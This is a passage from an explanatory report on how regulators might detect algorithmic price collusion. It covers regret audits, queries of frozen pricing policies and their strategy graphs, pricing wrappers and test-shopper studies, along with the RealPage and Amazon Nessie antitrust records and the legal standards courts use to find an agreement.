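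Even if an auditor allowed a narrower range of costs, up to only 0.2, it would excuse most of the seller's regret. Against a rival at 0.65, a steady price of 0.60 is the best price for a seller with a cost of 0.26. In this market, regret grows with the square of the distance between the assumed cost and 0.26, so it falls from 0.0065 at the true cost of 0.1 to 0.0009 at a cost of 0.2.

Even an auditor that knows the cost can miss a large price rise. If both sellers in the main example market charge 1.60 instead of 1.47, their markups are more than a quarter higher and their profits 22% higher. Yet neither could raise its profit by more than 2% by changing its own price, because a small departure from the best price reduces a seller's profit very little. To detect price rises half as large, an auditor needs a target regret about a quarter as large, which takes about 16 times as many rounds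 by the formula above.

The simulation results also look more precise than those of a formal audit would be, because Hartline and colleagues compared their regret estimates directly with the threshold, without the margin for error. By their formula, the margin at 95% confidence would have been about 150, in a market where no seller can earn as much as 1 per round, so every seller would have failed the complete procedure.

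Hartline and colleagues address the problem of unknown costs by using a distinction from US antitrust law. Some practices, such as price fixing, are illegal regardless of their effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their purpose and effects in the particular market. The paper proposes that failing the audit be illegal regardless of its effects, and that a rule-of-reason inquiry decide which costs are plausible. If a software company supplies the pricing program, regulators could also require the program to log the cost that the seller entered. That would narrow the range of plausible costs to a single figure, provided the seller entered its true cost.

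### A learner and a rival that exploits it

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2025) proved that prices can also be high when only one seller has low regret. One seller uses a program that guarantees no regret, and the other knows this and chooses its prices to earn the most against that program. Prices can then end up near the monopoly level, although neither seller threatens to punish the other.

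A pricing algorithm can have no regret even when customers pay far more than the competitive price. In Asker and colleagues' market, customers buy from the cheaper seller, the cost is 2 and the monopoly price is 10. One seller can exploit a rival that uses a learning algorithm by charging 10 in half the periods, chosen at random, and 5.50 in the other half. The learner can then charge 9.90 and sell in half the periods, for an average profit of 3.95, or charge 5.40 and always sell, for 3.40. It settles on 9.90 and has no regret. The exploiting seller earns 1.75 on average, far more than it would by competing, and customers pay 7.70 on average when the competitive price is a little over 2.

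An auditor that examined only the learner would find nothing wrong. The exploiting seller would fail the audit whatever its cost, because whenever it charged 5.50, it could have charged 9.80 and still made the sale. Hartline and colleagues give this response to the result, and add that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret at their true costs and still keep prices above the competitive level. Their argument holds only if the auditor examines every seller, including any that set prices by hand.

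Some sellers that exploit their rivals are harder to catch. In the earlier example of sellers with different speeds, the slower seller charged 1.64 because it expected the faster one to follow with 1.54. A seller could exploit a learning program in the same way by keeping its price at 1.64 until the program settled on its best response. The seller's regret would be about 0.017 at its true cost of 1 but zero at a cost of 1.24, so it would pass the test if the auditor considered 1.24 plausible.

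Whether such a seller is colluding is also debatable. Hartline points out that an outsider cannot distinguish it from a seller that posts a high price without knowing whether the price is good. He regards both as non-competitive but leaves open whether either is colluding.

### Competence and objective

Nekipelov and colleagues infer what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that the advertiser is competent. The audit tests whether a seller pursues profit competently, on the assumption that the seller wants profit. Neither method can check both assumptions at once, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed in general terms that the same behaviour can come from a different objective or from less skill.

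The table shows the audit's results for pairs of sellers in the main example market, assuming the auditor knows the true cost, which is 1, and has enough data. The results leave out the cost of experimenting.

| Both sellers' software | Objective | Price | Regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best price for the current period | Own profit | 1.47 | 0 | Pass |
| Has learned to punish price cuts | Own long-run profit | 1.78 | 0.032 | Fail |
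| Maximises the sellers' joint profit | Joint profit | 1.93 | 0.074 | Fail |
| Maximises revenue | Revenue | 0.50 | 0.26 | Fail |
| Always charges a fixed price that happens to be right | None | 1.47 | 0 | Pass |

A program with no objective passes, while the one in the second row, whose only objective is its own profit, fails. Calvano and colleagues simulated this kind of seller, which would usually not increase its profit by cutting its price. It fails because regret compares its profit with what it would have earned if its rival had not reacted.

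Another measure, policy regret, does take the rival's reactions into account, and by that measure the punishing seller may have done nothing wrong. Hartline and colleagues reject policy regret as a standard because they regard high prices that depend on rivals' reactions as collusion. Whether a patient seller counts as competitive therefore depends on which measure the regulator chooses, and the data cannot show which measure is right.

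A seller may fail the test because it is colluding, exploiting a rival, pursuing something other than profit, or simply bad at pricing, like the memoryless Q-learning sellers that stopped exploring too early. Hartline and colleagues argue that sellers who are bad at pricing deserve little sympathy, since good algorithms are freely available and a firm has no reasonable business purpose in using a bad one. That is a fair argument for a rule about which software firms may use, but a poor basis for concluding that a firm that failed the test meant to keep prices high.

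A pass is more useful to a regulator that cares about conduct and outcomes. If every seller in a market passes at its true cost, their prices are close to a correlated equilibrium, in which each seller's price is its best response given what it knows. Customers then pay roughly competitive prices, whatever the programs were built to maximise. However, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing one firm at a time can miss coordination that is visible only by comparing several firms' data.

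To tell the punishing seller apart from one that is merely stuck at a high price, a regulator would have to see how each responds to a rival's price cut. The audit's log contains the seller's own prices and sales but not its rivals' prices, so the auditor could not match the seller's response to a rival's cut.

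## Querying an algorithm directly

A regulator that can run a seller's program can enter a lower price for a rival and record what the program would charge next, without waiting for the rival to cut its price. In the example market with 15 possible prices, a policy contains a response to each of the 225 combinations of last period's prices. If both sellers have settled at constant prices, an observer of the market sees only one of those responses, but a regulator with access to the programs can collect all 225 without knowing anyone's costs or sales.

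### A ban on certain pricing rules

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposed making such queries the basis of a new offence. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. In his account, courts look for communication because the strategies exist only in managers' heads. A program's strategy can be inspected, so the law could prohibit certain pricing rules outright, whether or not the firms had agreed to use them. He suggests that the US FTC could enforce the ban under its power to act against "unfair methods of competition".

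Investigators could prove a violation by static testing, or reading the program without running it. This may work for Q-learning, because the table of estimates contains the whole policy. It is unlikely to work for neural networks, so Harrington expects investigators to rely on dynamic testing. They would feed the program various prices, costs and demand conditions and record the prices it sets.

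The harder task is deciding which rules to ban. In Harrington's illustration, a market with only two prices, the ban could cover any rule that depends on a rival's past price. He does not recommend this for real markets, where a seller may need rivals' prices to estimate its own demand. A ban on answering a price cut with a price cut would also be too broad, because a seller may do this just to maximise its own profit each period. In the example market, such a seller with a cost of 1.53 lowers its price from 1.93 to 1.87 when its rival cuts to 1.66. The law would have to specify how large or how long a response must be to count as punishment, and the right threshold varies with costs and demand.

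Harrington would judge each possible ban by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it covers a collusive program divided by the chance that it covers a competitive one. A ban that covered 80% of collusive programs and 5% of competitive ones would have a ratio of 16. To find properties worth banning, researchers would simulate many markets and look for those that programs have when prices are high but not when prices are competitive. They would then rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden and check that high prices became rarer.

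He is optimistic that such properties exist, because the legitimate benefits of pricing software, such as better demand estimates and quicker adjustment to market conditions, do not depend on influencing rivals' future prices. Brown and MacKay's work on differences in pricing speed is a reason for doubt. In their model, the faster seller only adjusts quickly to current prices, but its speed alone leads the slower seller to charge more.

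Harrington also discusses two practical objections. The first, which Hartline and colleagues also raised, is that there may be too many possible inputs to test. He replies that investigators could choose a representative set of cost and demand conditions and vary only the rivals' prices. The second is that a learning program changes, so the version investigators test may differ from the one that set the suspicious prices. Harrington hopes that the relevant properties will be fairly stable even if the program keeps adjusting its prices. Neither reply addresses software that recognises a test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's did.

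### A graph of every response

Eschenbaum and Meylahn freeze both sellers' policies, so that each pair of prices leads to exactly one pair in the next period. An auditor with a complete set of responses could then draw a strategy graph, with a dot for every possible pair and an arrow from each dot to the dot for the next pair. From any dot, the arrows eventually lead to an attractor, which is either a pair that leads back to itself or a repeating cycle of pairs.

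Suppose each seller in the example market can charge a low (1.47), middle (1.70) or high (1.93) price, which gives nine pairs of prices. In a competitive graph, the arrows from all nine pairs, including low–low itself, point to low–low, meaning that both sellers charge the low price next period whatever they charged last period.

In a collusive graph, the price pair high–high points to itself and low–low points to high–high. The other seven pairs all point to low–low. Suppose both sellers are charging the high price and one cuts to the middle price. Both then charge the low price for one period and return to the high price. The cut raises the seller's profit from 0.34 to 0.41 for one period, but lowers it to 0.22 in the next. This reduces the seller's total discounted profit if its discount factor is above about 0.63.

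Punishment creates a bottleneck because every route back to high–high passes through low–low. If the sellers could return directly to the high price, a price cut would be profitable. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this pattern in several ways. Maximum betweenness is the number of pairs whose routes pass through the busiest pair outside the attractor, including that pair itself. Attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that point to the attractor, and average path length is the average number of steps needed to reach it.

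| Measure | Competitive graph above | Collusive graph above | Correlation with collusion index, 101 equilibria | Correlation with collusion index, 1,800 trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | +0.94 | +0.67 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Average path length | 0.89 | 1.67 | +0.87 | +0.57 |

An auditor can calculate all three measures without knowing costs, demand or even which dots stand for high prices. They work very well on the 101 equilibria of the three-price market. Maximum betweenness is 1 in all 28 equilibria where the main outcome is the competitive price, and at least 5 in all 25 where the main outcome is the joint-profit price.

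Learned policies are messier because they also include preferred prices for situations the program rarely met in training. To test the measures on such policies, Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 possible prices. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95 because no pairs ended up competing at 0.95, so using only that value would have left no competitive graphs to compare with the collusive ones. The average collusion index rose from 20% for the least patient sellers to 65% for the most patient.

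Across all the pairs of sellers, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.67 in size. Maximum betweenness had the strongest correlation, but it accounts for less than half of the variation in the index. Among the most patient sellers, the correlation was stronger for maximum betweenness, at 0.73, but weaker for attractor in-degree (−0.56) and average path length (0.24). When the index for these patient sellers was above 80%, a single pair of prices typically lay on the routes of 223 of the 224 other price pairs. Among the least patient sellers, who rarely colluded, the measures had almost no relation to the index.

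### What the graph misses

The measures can produce false positives. The frozen policies that Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched with new partners mostly priced competitively, but their graphs still had large bottlenecks left over from training. The busiest pair of prices lay on 89 routes on average, and within this group maximum betweenness was almost unrelated to the index.

The measures also miss sellers that punish a price cut permanently. In the three-price market, such a graph has two attractors. High–high points to itself, and the other eight pairs, including low–low, all point to low–low. Sellers that start at the high price stay there because any cut would end the high price permanently. But the measures use only the largest connected part of the graph, which here looks exactly like competition. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, 27 contain a collusive outcome hidden in this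 way.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that learning rarely produces such policies. In about 98% of their runs, the sellers' final prices belonged to the largest part of the graph. But a programmer could easily write a rule of permanent punishment by hand, so the measures are least reliable for firms that set out to collude.

An auditor could avoid this error by keeping the prices attached to the graph. Zhou's 2026 preprint *Beyond price traces* takes this approach, according to Eschenbaum and Meylahn. Zhou combines an audit of frozen policies with statistics from observed prices, classifies each attractor by its price level and how many states lead to it, and studies ways to remove high-priced attractors. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar method that scores each attractor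 by where its average price lies relative to the competitive and joint-profit prices, then weights the score by the share of states that lead there.

If punishment is permanent, this method would list high–high as a high-priced attractor but give it a weight of only one-ninth, even if the sellers had charged the high price for years. An auditor should therefore also check which attractor the market is in. Because the method requires the competitive and joint-profit prices, the auditor again needs to know costs and demand.

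These graphs quickly become too large to query in full. If n sellers each choose from k prices and remember m periods, there are k^(nm) states. Two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one period have 225 states, but three sellers with a memory of two periods have more than 11 million. A program that keeps learning, or chooses its prices partly at random, has no single fixed graph. The auditor must also confirm that the policy it queried is the one the firm uses in the market.

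Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their method as a screen, not as a finding of collusion, and offer no cutoff that applies across markets. A bottleneck may come from an operational constraint, or from an arbitrary response to a situation the program rarely encountered. They state that the graph cannot identify agreement, intent or competitive harm. An authority could use the method as they suggest, to find particular responses that deserve a closer look.

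### Whether the response really deters price cuts

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) looked more closely at 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers trained in the 15-price market. They first repeated the forced price cut on the frozen policies and got the familiar result. The rival's price fell in 99% of pairs, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98%, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

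They then asked whether this return was a response to the cut in particular. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price, the other still lowered its own in 960 pairs. Even pairs of untrained policies, based on random numbers, returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, although they took about 14 periods instead of five.

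These results show that a regulator cannot infer punishment from a return to high prices, but they do not rule punishment out. In all 25 fully collusive equilibria in the three-price market, every state also leads to a single attractor. In one of the equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn draw, sellers hold the middle price and respond to a price rise with the same period of low prices as to a cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a genuine punishment strategy may react to rises as well as cuts.

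Their calculation of the best possible deviation is stronger evidence. Once a policy is frozen, an auditor can calculate the most profitable long-run plan against it, including how to price after the rival reacts. Following this plan would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The sellers' responses deterred a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy, but not a well-planned series of price changes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because neither program tried the profitable plan, even though it would have worked.

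This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiment, where Calvano and colleagues found an average shortfall in sellers' profit of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure includes only what a seller could gain by changing one price and then following its usual policy. They also used a different training procedure. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to establish how large the gain usually is.

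Their study also shows that a program can easily behave differently in a test than in the market, even if the firm isn't cheating. When they paired sellers from separate training runs, a collusion index based on prices fell from 67% to 13%. A regulator that obtained one firm's program and tested it against a substitute rival would probably see competitive prices, even if the program was charging high prices in the market. The regulator has to query both programs to learn how the two sellers behave together.

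The best-deviation test requires information about costs and demand as well as queries, because the auditor has to calculate profits. With that information, the auditor could distinguish high prices that depend on an effective threat from high prices that a more capable rival would undercut. This distinction would still not reveal a difference in objective, because every seller in these experiments was programmed to maximise its own profit.

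### A wrapper around the program

In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) propose a way to control a pricing program without examining it. They would require firms to place the program inside a "pricing wrapper", separate software that decides whether to follow its recommendations. The wrapper records each recommendation along with the seller's costs, prices and profits, and occasionally tries other prices to estimate how much those prices would earn.

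The wrapper uses these records to estimate two kinds of regret at each level of cost. One is much like the calibrated regret in the audit of pricing logs. The other is the profit the seller gave up by not following the program's recommendation. Mathematicians have known since 2000 how to reduce regrets of this kind towards zero over time.

If both programs in the example market kept recommending 1.93, each wrapper would detect that its seller could earn 0.41 instead of 0.34 by charging 1.66, and would start to override the recommendation. As both wrappers kept adjusting, prices would fall towards 1.47. If every seller has a wrapper, prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the single-period market, so the programs cannot sustain high prices through future rewards and punishments. A wrapper would mostly follow the recommendations of a program that raises current profit by predicting demand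 well.

The regulator would not have to understand the program, simulate it or approve it in advance. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long that would take in a realistic market. The log audit's enormous data requirements suggest that it could take too long to be useful. A seller could also weaken the wrapper by overstating its cost.

Judging prices by current profit causes another difficulty. A new firm may have good reason to charge less than the price that maximises its current profit, for example to build market share or to gain experience that lowers its costs. A firm with a backlog of orders may reasonably charge more. Chassang and Ortner recognise that a wrapper would interfere with such pricing. If regulators allowed firms to count future profits, however, a firm could include the effects of reward and punishment in them. The paper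 leaves open how regulators could permit such pricing without also letting firms count those effects.

A wrapper changes the outcome without revealing the program's objective. Chassang and Ortner separately propose outside audits, which could provide evidence of what managers knew. If an auditor told a firm that its program punished price cuts and the firm kept using it, the managers could no longer claim ignorance. Chassang and Ortner warn that firms may avoid learning how their programs behave for this reason.

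### Test shoppers

Investigators without access to the program can still choose some of its inputs by posing as customers. They control the time, the location and the account they use, but not the seller's costs or its rivals' prices. In an early example from 2015, Chen, Mislove and Wilson ran many copies of Uber's passenger app at once to compare prices in different places.

*Mining Open Datasets for Transparency in Taxi Transport in Metropolitan Environments* (2015) used prices for 800 routes that people had looked up in the researchers' own app. It found that surge pricing, in which Uber multiplies its normal fare when demand is high relative to the number of available drivers, was not rare. But the study notes that the pattern of surges could change because supply and demand shifted or because Uber altered its algorithm. The prices alone were not enough to determine how the surge mechanism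 worked.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an experiment with a larger group of test shoppers on the grocery delivery platform Instacart. The think tank ran it with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union in September 2025. Volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their baskets and sent in screenshots of the prices. They all added the items at the same time, so changes over time could not explain any differences in price. Of 437 participants, 193 provided data complete enough to analyse, covering three Safeway and two Target stores.

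About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The total cost of a basket varied by about 7%. Shoppers also fell into distinct groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven such groups, which is strong evidence that the price differences were deliberate and set by software.

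The researchers then looked for what determined a shopper's group. Location did not seem to be the cause, because 14 people in one conference room saw the same kind of variation. Age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart did not explain the differences either. However, the five tests included only 193 people in total, and the researchers did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests, so they could have missed modest effects of personal data.

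Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price tests at random and did not use personal or demographic data. The results are consistent with that account but do not confirm it, because the prices could also have depended on something the study did not measure. Investigators could test the claim more directly by creating accounts and randomly giving them different shopping histories. Any consistent price difference between the groups would then have to come from the histories.

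Even if the prices were random, that would not reveal their purpose. A retailer that wants the highest profit and one that wants to sell as many groceries as possible both need to know how customers respond to price, and could learn it from the same experiment. The evidence about purpose came from the companies' statements, and it was mixed. Instacart said the tests helped retailers "keep essential items affordable". In its marketing, it claimed that Eversight, the pricing software behind the tests, could increase a store's sales by 1–3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2–5%.

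The shoppers could not tell whose prices they were seeing. Target said that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it collected Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large the charge should be. An observer who used those prices to infer Target's objective would have mistaken Instacart's pricing for Target's.

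Vimal (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool* that the FTC demanded information about Eversight in December 2025. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In its announcement, Instacart said that the tests had never been based on supply or demand, personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Test shoppers can no longer check that claim because the program no longer sets prices. However, James lists Instacart among the nine companies that the FTC ordered in October 2026 to document their pricing.

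## What documents, code and court cases have revealed

An authority with legal powers can read what managers wrote about their pricing software and question them under oath. Much of what outsiders know about the purpose of commercial pricing software comes from such records, especially those in the US cases against RealPage and Amazon. Neither case has gone to trial, so the published extracts are still only those the accusers chose.

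### What people said RealPage's software was for

The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the plaintiffs added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Their amended complaint, reprinted in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), draws on internal documents and sworn testimony. RealPage described its software as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", which a landlord that cared only about its own profit would also want. One of RealPage's vice presidents came closer to describing joint-profit maximisation. He saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing, and expected that if enough of them used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

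Other passages suggest that the software was meant to raise each landlord's own profit. RealPage told prospective customers that rivals' lease data would help them outperform competing properties by 2–7%, which cannot be true of every property if the competitors use the software too. It also told one landlord that the data could reveal when to make "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". Better information about demand could justify the larger increase on its own.

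Sales talk is better evidence of what customers thought they were buying than of what the code does. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme that Harms Millions* quotes a landlord who called the use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing". This is the most damaging quotation, but according to the amended complaint, the landlord was discussing a different RealPage product.

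The testimony about data is firmer. A revenue management director at Greystar, one of the landlords, testified that she understood that Greystar and competing users had agreed with RealPage to pool their data. Her testimony is of little use for inferring the software's objective, but it is directly relevant to whether there was an agreement.

### What the software did

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the three forecasting models in AI Revenue Management, the successor to YieldStar. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment at a particular property. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal offer and one after. RealPage trained the models on private data from competing landlords. A landlord maximising its own profit would need the same forecasts,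 so regulators cannot tell from the models alone whose profits the software maximises.

Other features could have aligned rents whatever the objective was. When a building had less than two years of its own records, the software could fill the gap with another building's data. Two competing buildings could then have the same estimated demand curve, and similar rents, even if no part of the code used a rival's profit in its calculations.

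The software also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the models and, according to the department, tended to push rents up. Mohan (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, gives the example of a "sold-out" mode that stops recommending lower prices once a building reaches a target, even if some apartments are still empty. Some guardrails limited decreases in rent. Suppose the best rent for an apartment rises by $100 one week and falls back the next. If the software can raise the rent by $100 a week but lower it by only $20, the rent rises at once and takes five weeks to return. A landlord using this rule would lose fewer tenants to its neighbours if they used it too.

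These records help interpret the rental conduct test, which favoured joint-profit maximisation among users of the same software. Pooled data, borrowed demand curves and guardrails could each have produced such rents even if the code had no joint-profit objective.

### A settlement about data, not objectives

In November 2025 RealPage and the federal government agreed on a proposed judgment that limits what data the software can use and how some of its features work.

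| Part of the software | Main limit in the proposed judgment |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | No private data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Private data only if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Geographic detail in existing models | Nothing narrower than a state |
| Geographic detail in future models trained on sensitive private data | Nothing narrower than the whole country |
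| Caps on rent changes | The same for increases and decreases, and chosen by each landlord |
| Automatic acceptance of recommendations | Only on terms that each landlord sets for itself |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend the term by up to 18 months. The settlement includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

None of these terms specifies what the software may maximise. That makes them easier to enforce, because a monitor can check a program's data inputs more easily than its objective. But the software can still use publicly advertised rents. The simulated Q-learning sellers learned to punish price cuts using only each other's public prices, so limits on private data would not prevent that kind of coordination.

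RealPage agreed to follow the settlement's terms while the court considered them, which also gives economists a change with a known date to study. If users' rents fall relative to other landlords' in areas where many nearby landlords use the software, pooled data or guardrails probably contributed to the higher rents. If rents don't change, something else may explain the higher rents, or landlords may have found other ways to coordinate.

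### RealPage's defence and the remaining claims

No court has found that RealPage broke the law, and the company denies that its software harmed renters. When RealPage announced the settlement, its lawyer Stephen Weissman said that its use of combined, anonymised private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. He pointed out that rents in signed leases are typically lower than advertised rents, so software that relied on advertised rents alone might recommend higher ones. But the claim about vacancies fits poorly with Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods, in which users' buildings had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used the same product.

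Several landlords have settled with the federal government too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed judgments for Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December. Willow Bridge followed in 2026, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on that agreement. The RealPage and LivCor settlements both require the companies to cooperate on the government's remaining claims, so each can produce evidence against the other defendants.

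Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of the case. The total is roughly a quarter of what Calder-Wang and Kim estimated joint pricing cost renters in a single year. But parties settle partly to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

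RealPage argued that its federal settlement had left nothing to decide in the states' case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, but a judge refused to dismiss the case around the start of October 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) lists nine states that are still plaintiffs. At this stage a judge considers only whether the alleged facts would break the law if true, so the ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

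### Amazon's Project Nessie

The records in the Amazon case describe a pricing algorithm's purpose more directly. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2023), filed with a group of states, alleges that Amazon tested in the early 2010s whether other online shops' software followed its prices. Amazon found internally that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". According to the complaint, it then built Project Nessie, an algorithm that predicted, for each product, whether the cheapest rivals would follow a price rise. The algorithm raised Amazon's price on products where they were likely to follow, and kept the higher price if they did.

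Amazon considered the risk worthwhile if other shops followed at least 20% of the time. Such a low rate can be enough in the example market, where a seller that raises its price from 1.47 to 1.93 gains about 0.11 per customer in each period if its rival follows immediately, and loses about 0.10 if the rival stays at 1.47. If the seller gives up on a failed rise after one week but can keep a successful one for four, it makes a net gain even when only one attempt in five succeeds.

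Amazon's own figures, as the FTC reports them, help identify Nessie's objective. In 2015 the program reduced revenue but added $363 million to profit. A firm trying to maximise revenue or sales volume would have switched it off. From 2016 to 2018 it added more than $1 billion to profit. Nothing in this account suggests that Amazon valued its rivals' profits. Rivals' prices rose because their software copied Amazon's prices, much as a fast seller matches a slow one in Brown and MacKay's model.

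An outsider would have had trouble detecting Amazon's Nessie pricing program from prices alone. The FTC alleges that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. It paused the program during the Christmas shopping season and its Prime Day sale, when media attention was greatest, so lower prices in those weeks would have looked like ordinary seasonal discounts. In January 2017, Amazon ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the holiday pause to recover the lost profit. An investigator who knows the dates can compare prices with the program on and off, without estimating anyone's costs.

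The FTC describes a second Amazon algorithm that copied rivals' price increases and cuts to the penny. Jeff Wilke, the executive who conceived it, allegedly wanted to avoid a "perfectly competitive market", and Amazon predicted that "prices will go up", even though matching a rival's discount looks like competition to shoppers. The German petrol stations that matched each other's price cuts within minutes also discouraged discounts, but Assad and colleagues had no internal documents to show whether anyone intended this.

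Amazon rejects this account of Nessie. A spokesman told Fortune (2023) that the program was meant to stop price matching from producing "unusual outcomes where prices became so low that they were unsustainable". He said Amazon had used it on a subset of products for a few years, found that it did not work as intended, and scrapped it. A rule that ends price wars would also raise prices, so a price increase alone would not contradict him. The FTC's strongest answer is that Nessie raised prices on products Amazon was already selling at a profit. A court will have to judge whether the full documents support this claim.

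The FTC's antitrust case against Amazon will go to trial in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* reports that in February 2026, as the two sides argued over missing evidence, the FTC accused Amazon executives of using Signal to hide the purpose of rules that allegedly kept prices up across online shops. Signal is a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Amazon called the accusation inflammatory. If managers stop writing down why they use a program, regulators will have to rely more on its behaviour.

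### An airline with divided departments

Internal records can also show that a firm's prices don't follow a single objective. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024), Ali Hortaçsu, Olivia Natan, Hayden Parsley, Timothy Schwieg and Kevin Williams studied a large US airline using its sales data, demand forecasts and internal pricing models. One department plans capacity, a second sets a menu of fares, and a third forecasts demand and runs the algorithm that selects which of those fares to offer.

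Hortaçsu and colleagues found that the airline's prices did not fit a model of a single decision-maker maximising profit. The forecasts were biased, and the pricing rule did not account for passengers who might respond to a high fare by switching to another of the airline's own flights.

An outsider who assumed profit maximisation would misread such prices. Suppose one firm owned both products in the example market but priced each as if a rival owned the other. It would charge 1.47 for each instead of 1.93. A regulator who assumed the firm was maximising its total profit would infer a marginal cost of about −2.89.

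That figure is absurd enough for a regulator to notice, but biased forecasts are harder to spot. Suppose an airline can sell its last seat today for $200 or hold it for a business traveller who would pay $400. Holding the seat earns more on average only if the chance that such a traveller appears is above 50%. If the algorithm forecasts a 60% chance when the true chance is 40%, it withdraws the $200 fare. An outsider sees only the $400 fare and might conclude that seats are scarce or that the airline faces little competition.

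The researchers could explain the prices once they modelled each department's task separately. They also estimated that the combined welfare of the airline and its customers would have been lower if the airline had priced like a single rational firm. A regulator that assumed the observed prices were optimal for the airline might therefore misjudge both the airline's market power and the effect of improving its software.

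### How courts decide whether there was an agreement

Even knowing a program's objective for certain would not settle most antitrust cases. In the federal RealPage case, the government alleged that landlords had agreed to share private data and to use the software to align rents. Each landlord had signed a contract with RealPage, not with its rivals. Lawyers call this arrangement "hub and spoke", and proving a conspiracy among the spokes, here the landlords, generally requires evidence of an understanding between them. Clifford Chance's *DOJ and Eight State Attorneys General File Civil Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2024) expresses doubt that separate contracts would be enough on their own, even if each landlord knew that its competitors had signed them too.

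Two federal appeals court rulings on hotel software suggest what plaintiffs need to allege. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a case about hotels in Las Vegas, where the plaintiffs did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case about hotels in Atlantic City. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) summarises the allegations that were sufficient: that the hotels gave current private data on prices and occupancy to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. All three concern how the hotels used the software, and a plaintiff could prove them without knowing what the software maximised.

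Alongside parallel prices, US courts require extra evidence that lawyers call "plus factors". The usual ones are a motive to conspire, acts that would have been against a firm's interest if it had acted alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or exchanges of information.

Economic evidence fits best under the second factor. A conduct test or regret calculation can show that a seller passed up profit, but a patient seller that expects retaliation would do the same without any agreement. US courts recognise this difficulty. In a 2004 case about flat glass, the Third Circuit said that the most important evidence will generally be non-economic.

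Economic evidence has more influence earlier in a case. An authority can cite suspicious prices as a reason to demand documents, because it does not have to prove an agreement before it investigates. Private plaintiffs must persuade a judge that their claim is plausible, usually before they have seen the defendants' records. If they go on to prove a violation, economists calculate damages by estimating what prices would have been without it.

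The standard of proof also differs between civil and criminal cases. Civil plaintiffs must show that an agreement probably existed, while in a criminal case the government must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, stressed this difference when he discussed the Atlantic City ruling in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, he also said that engineers, data scientists, salespeople and executives may each know only part of how a pricing arrangement works. The department therefore encourages firms and employees to come forward by offering leniency to firms and rewards to whistleblowers.

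### New laws and investigations

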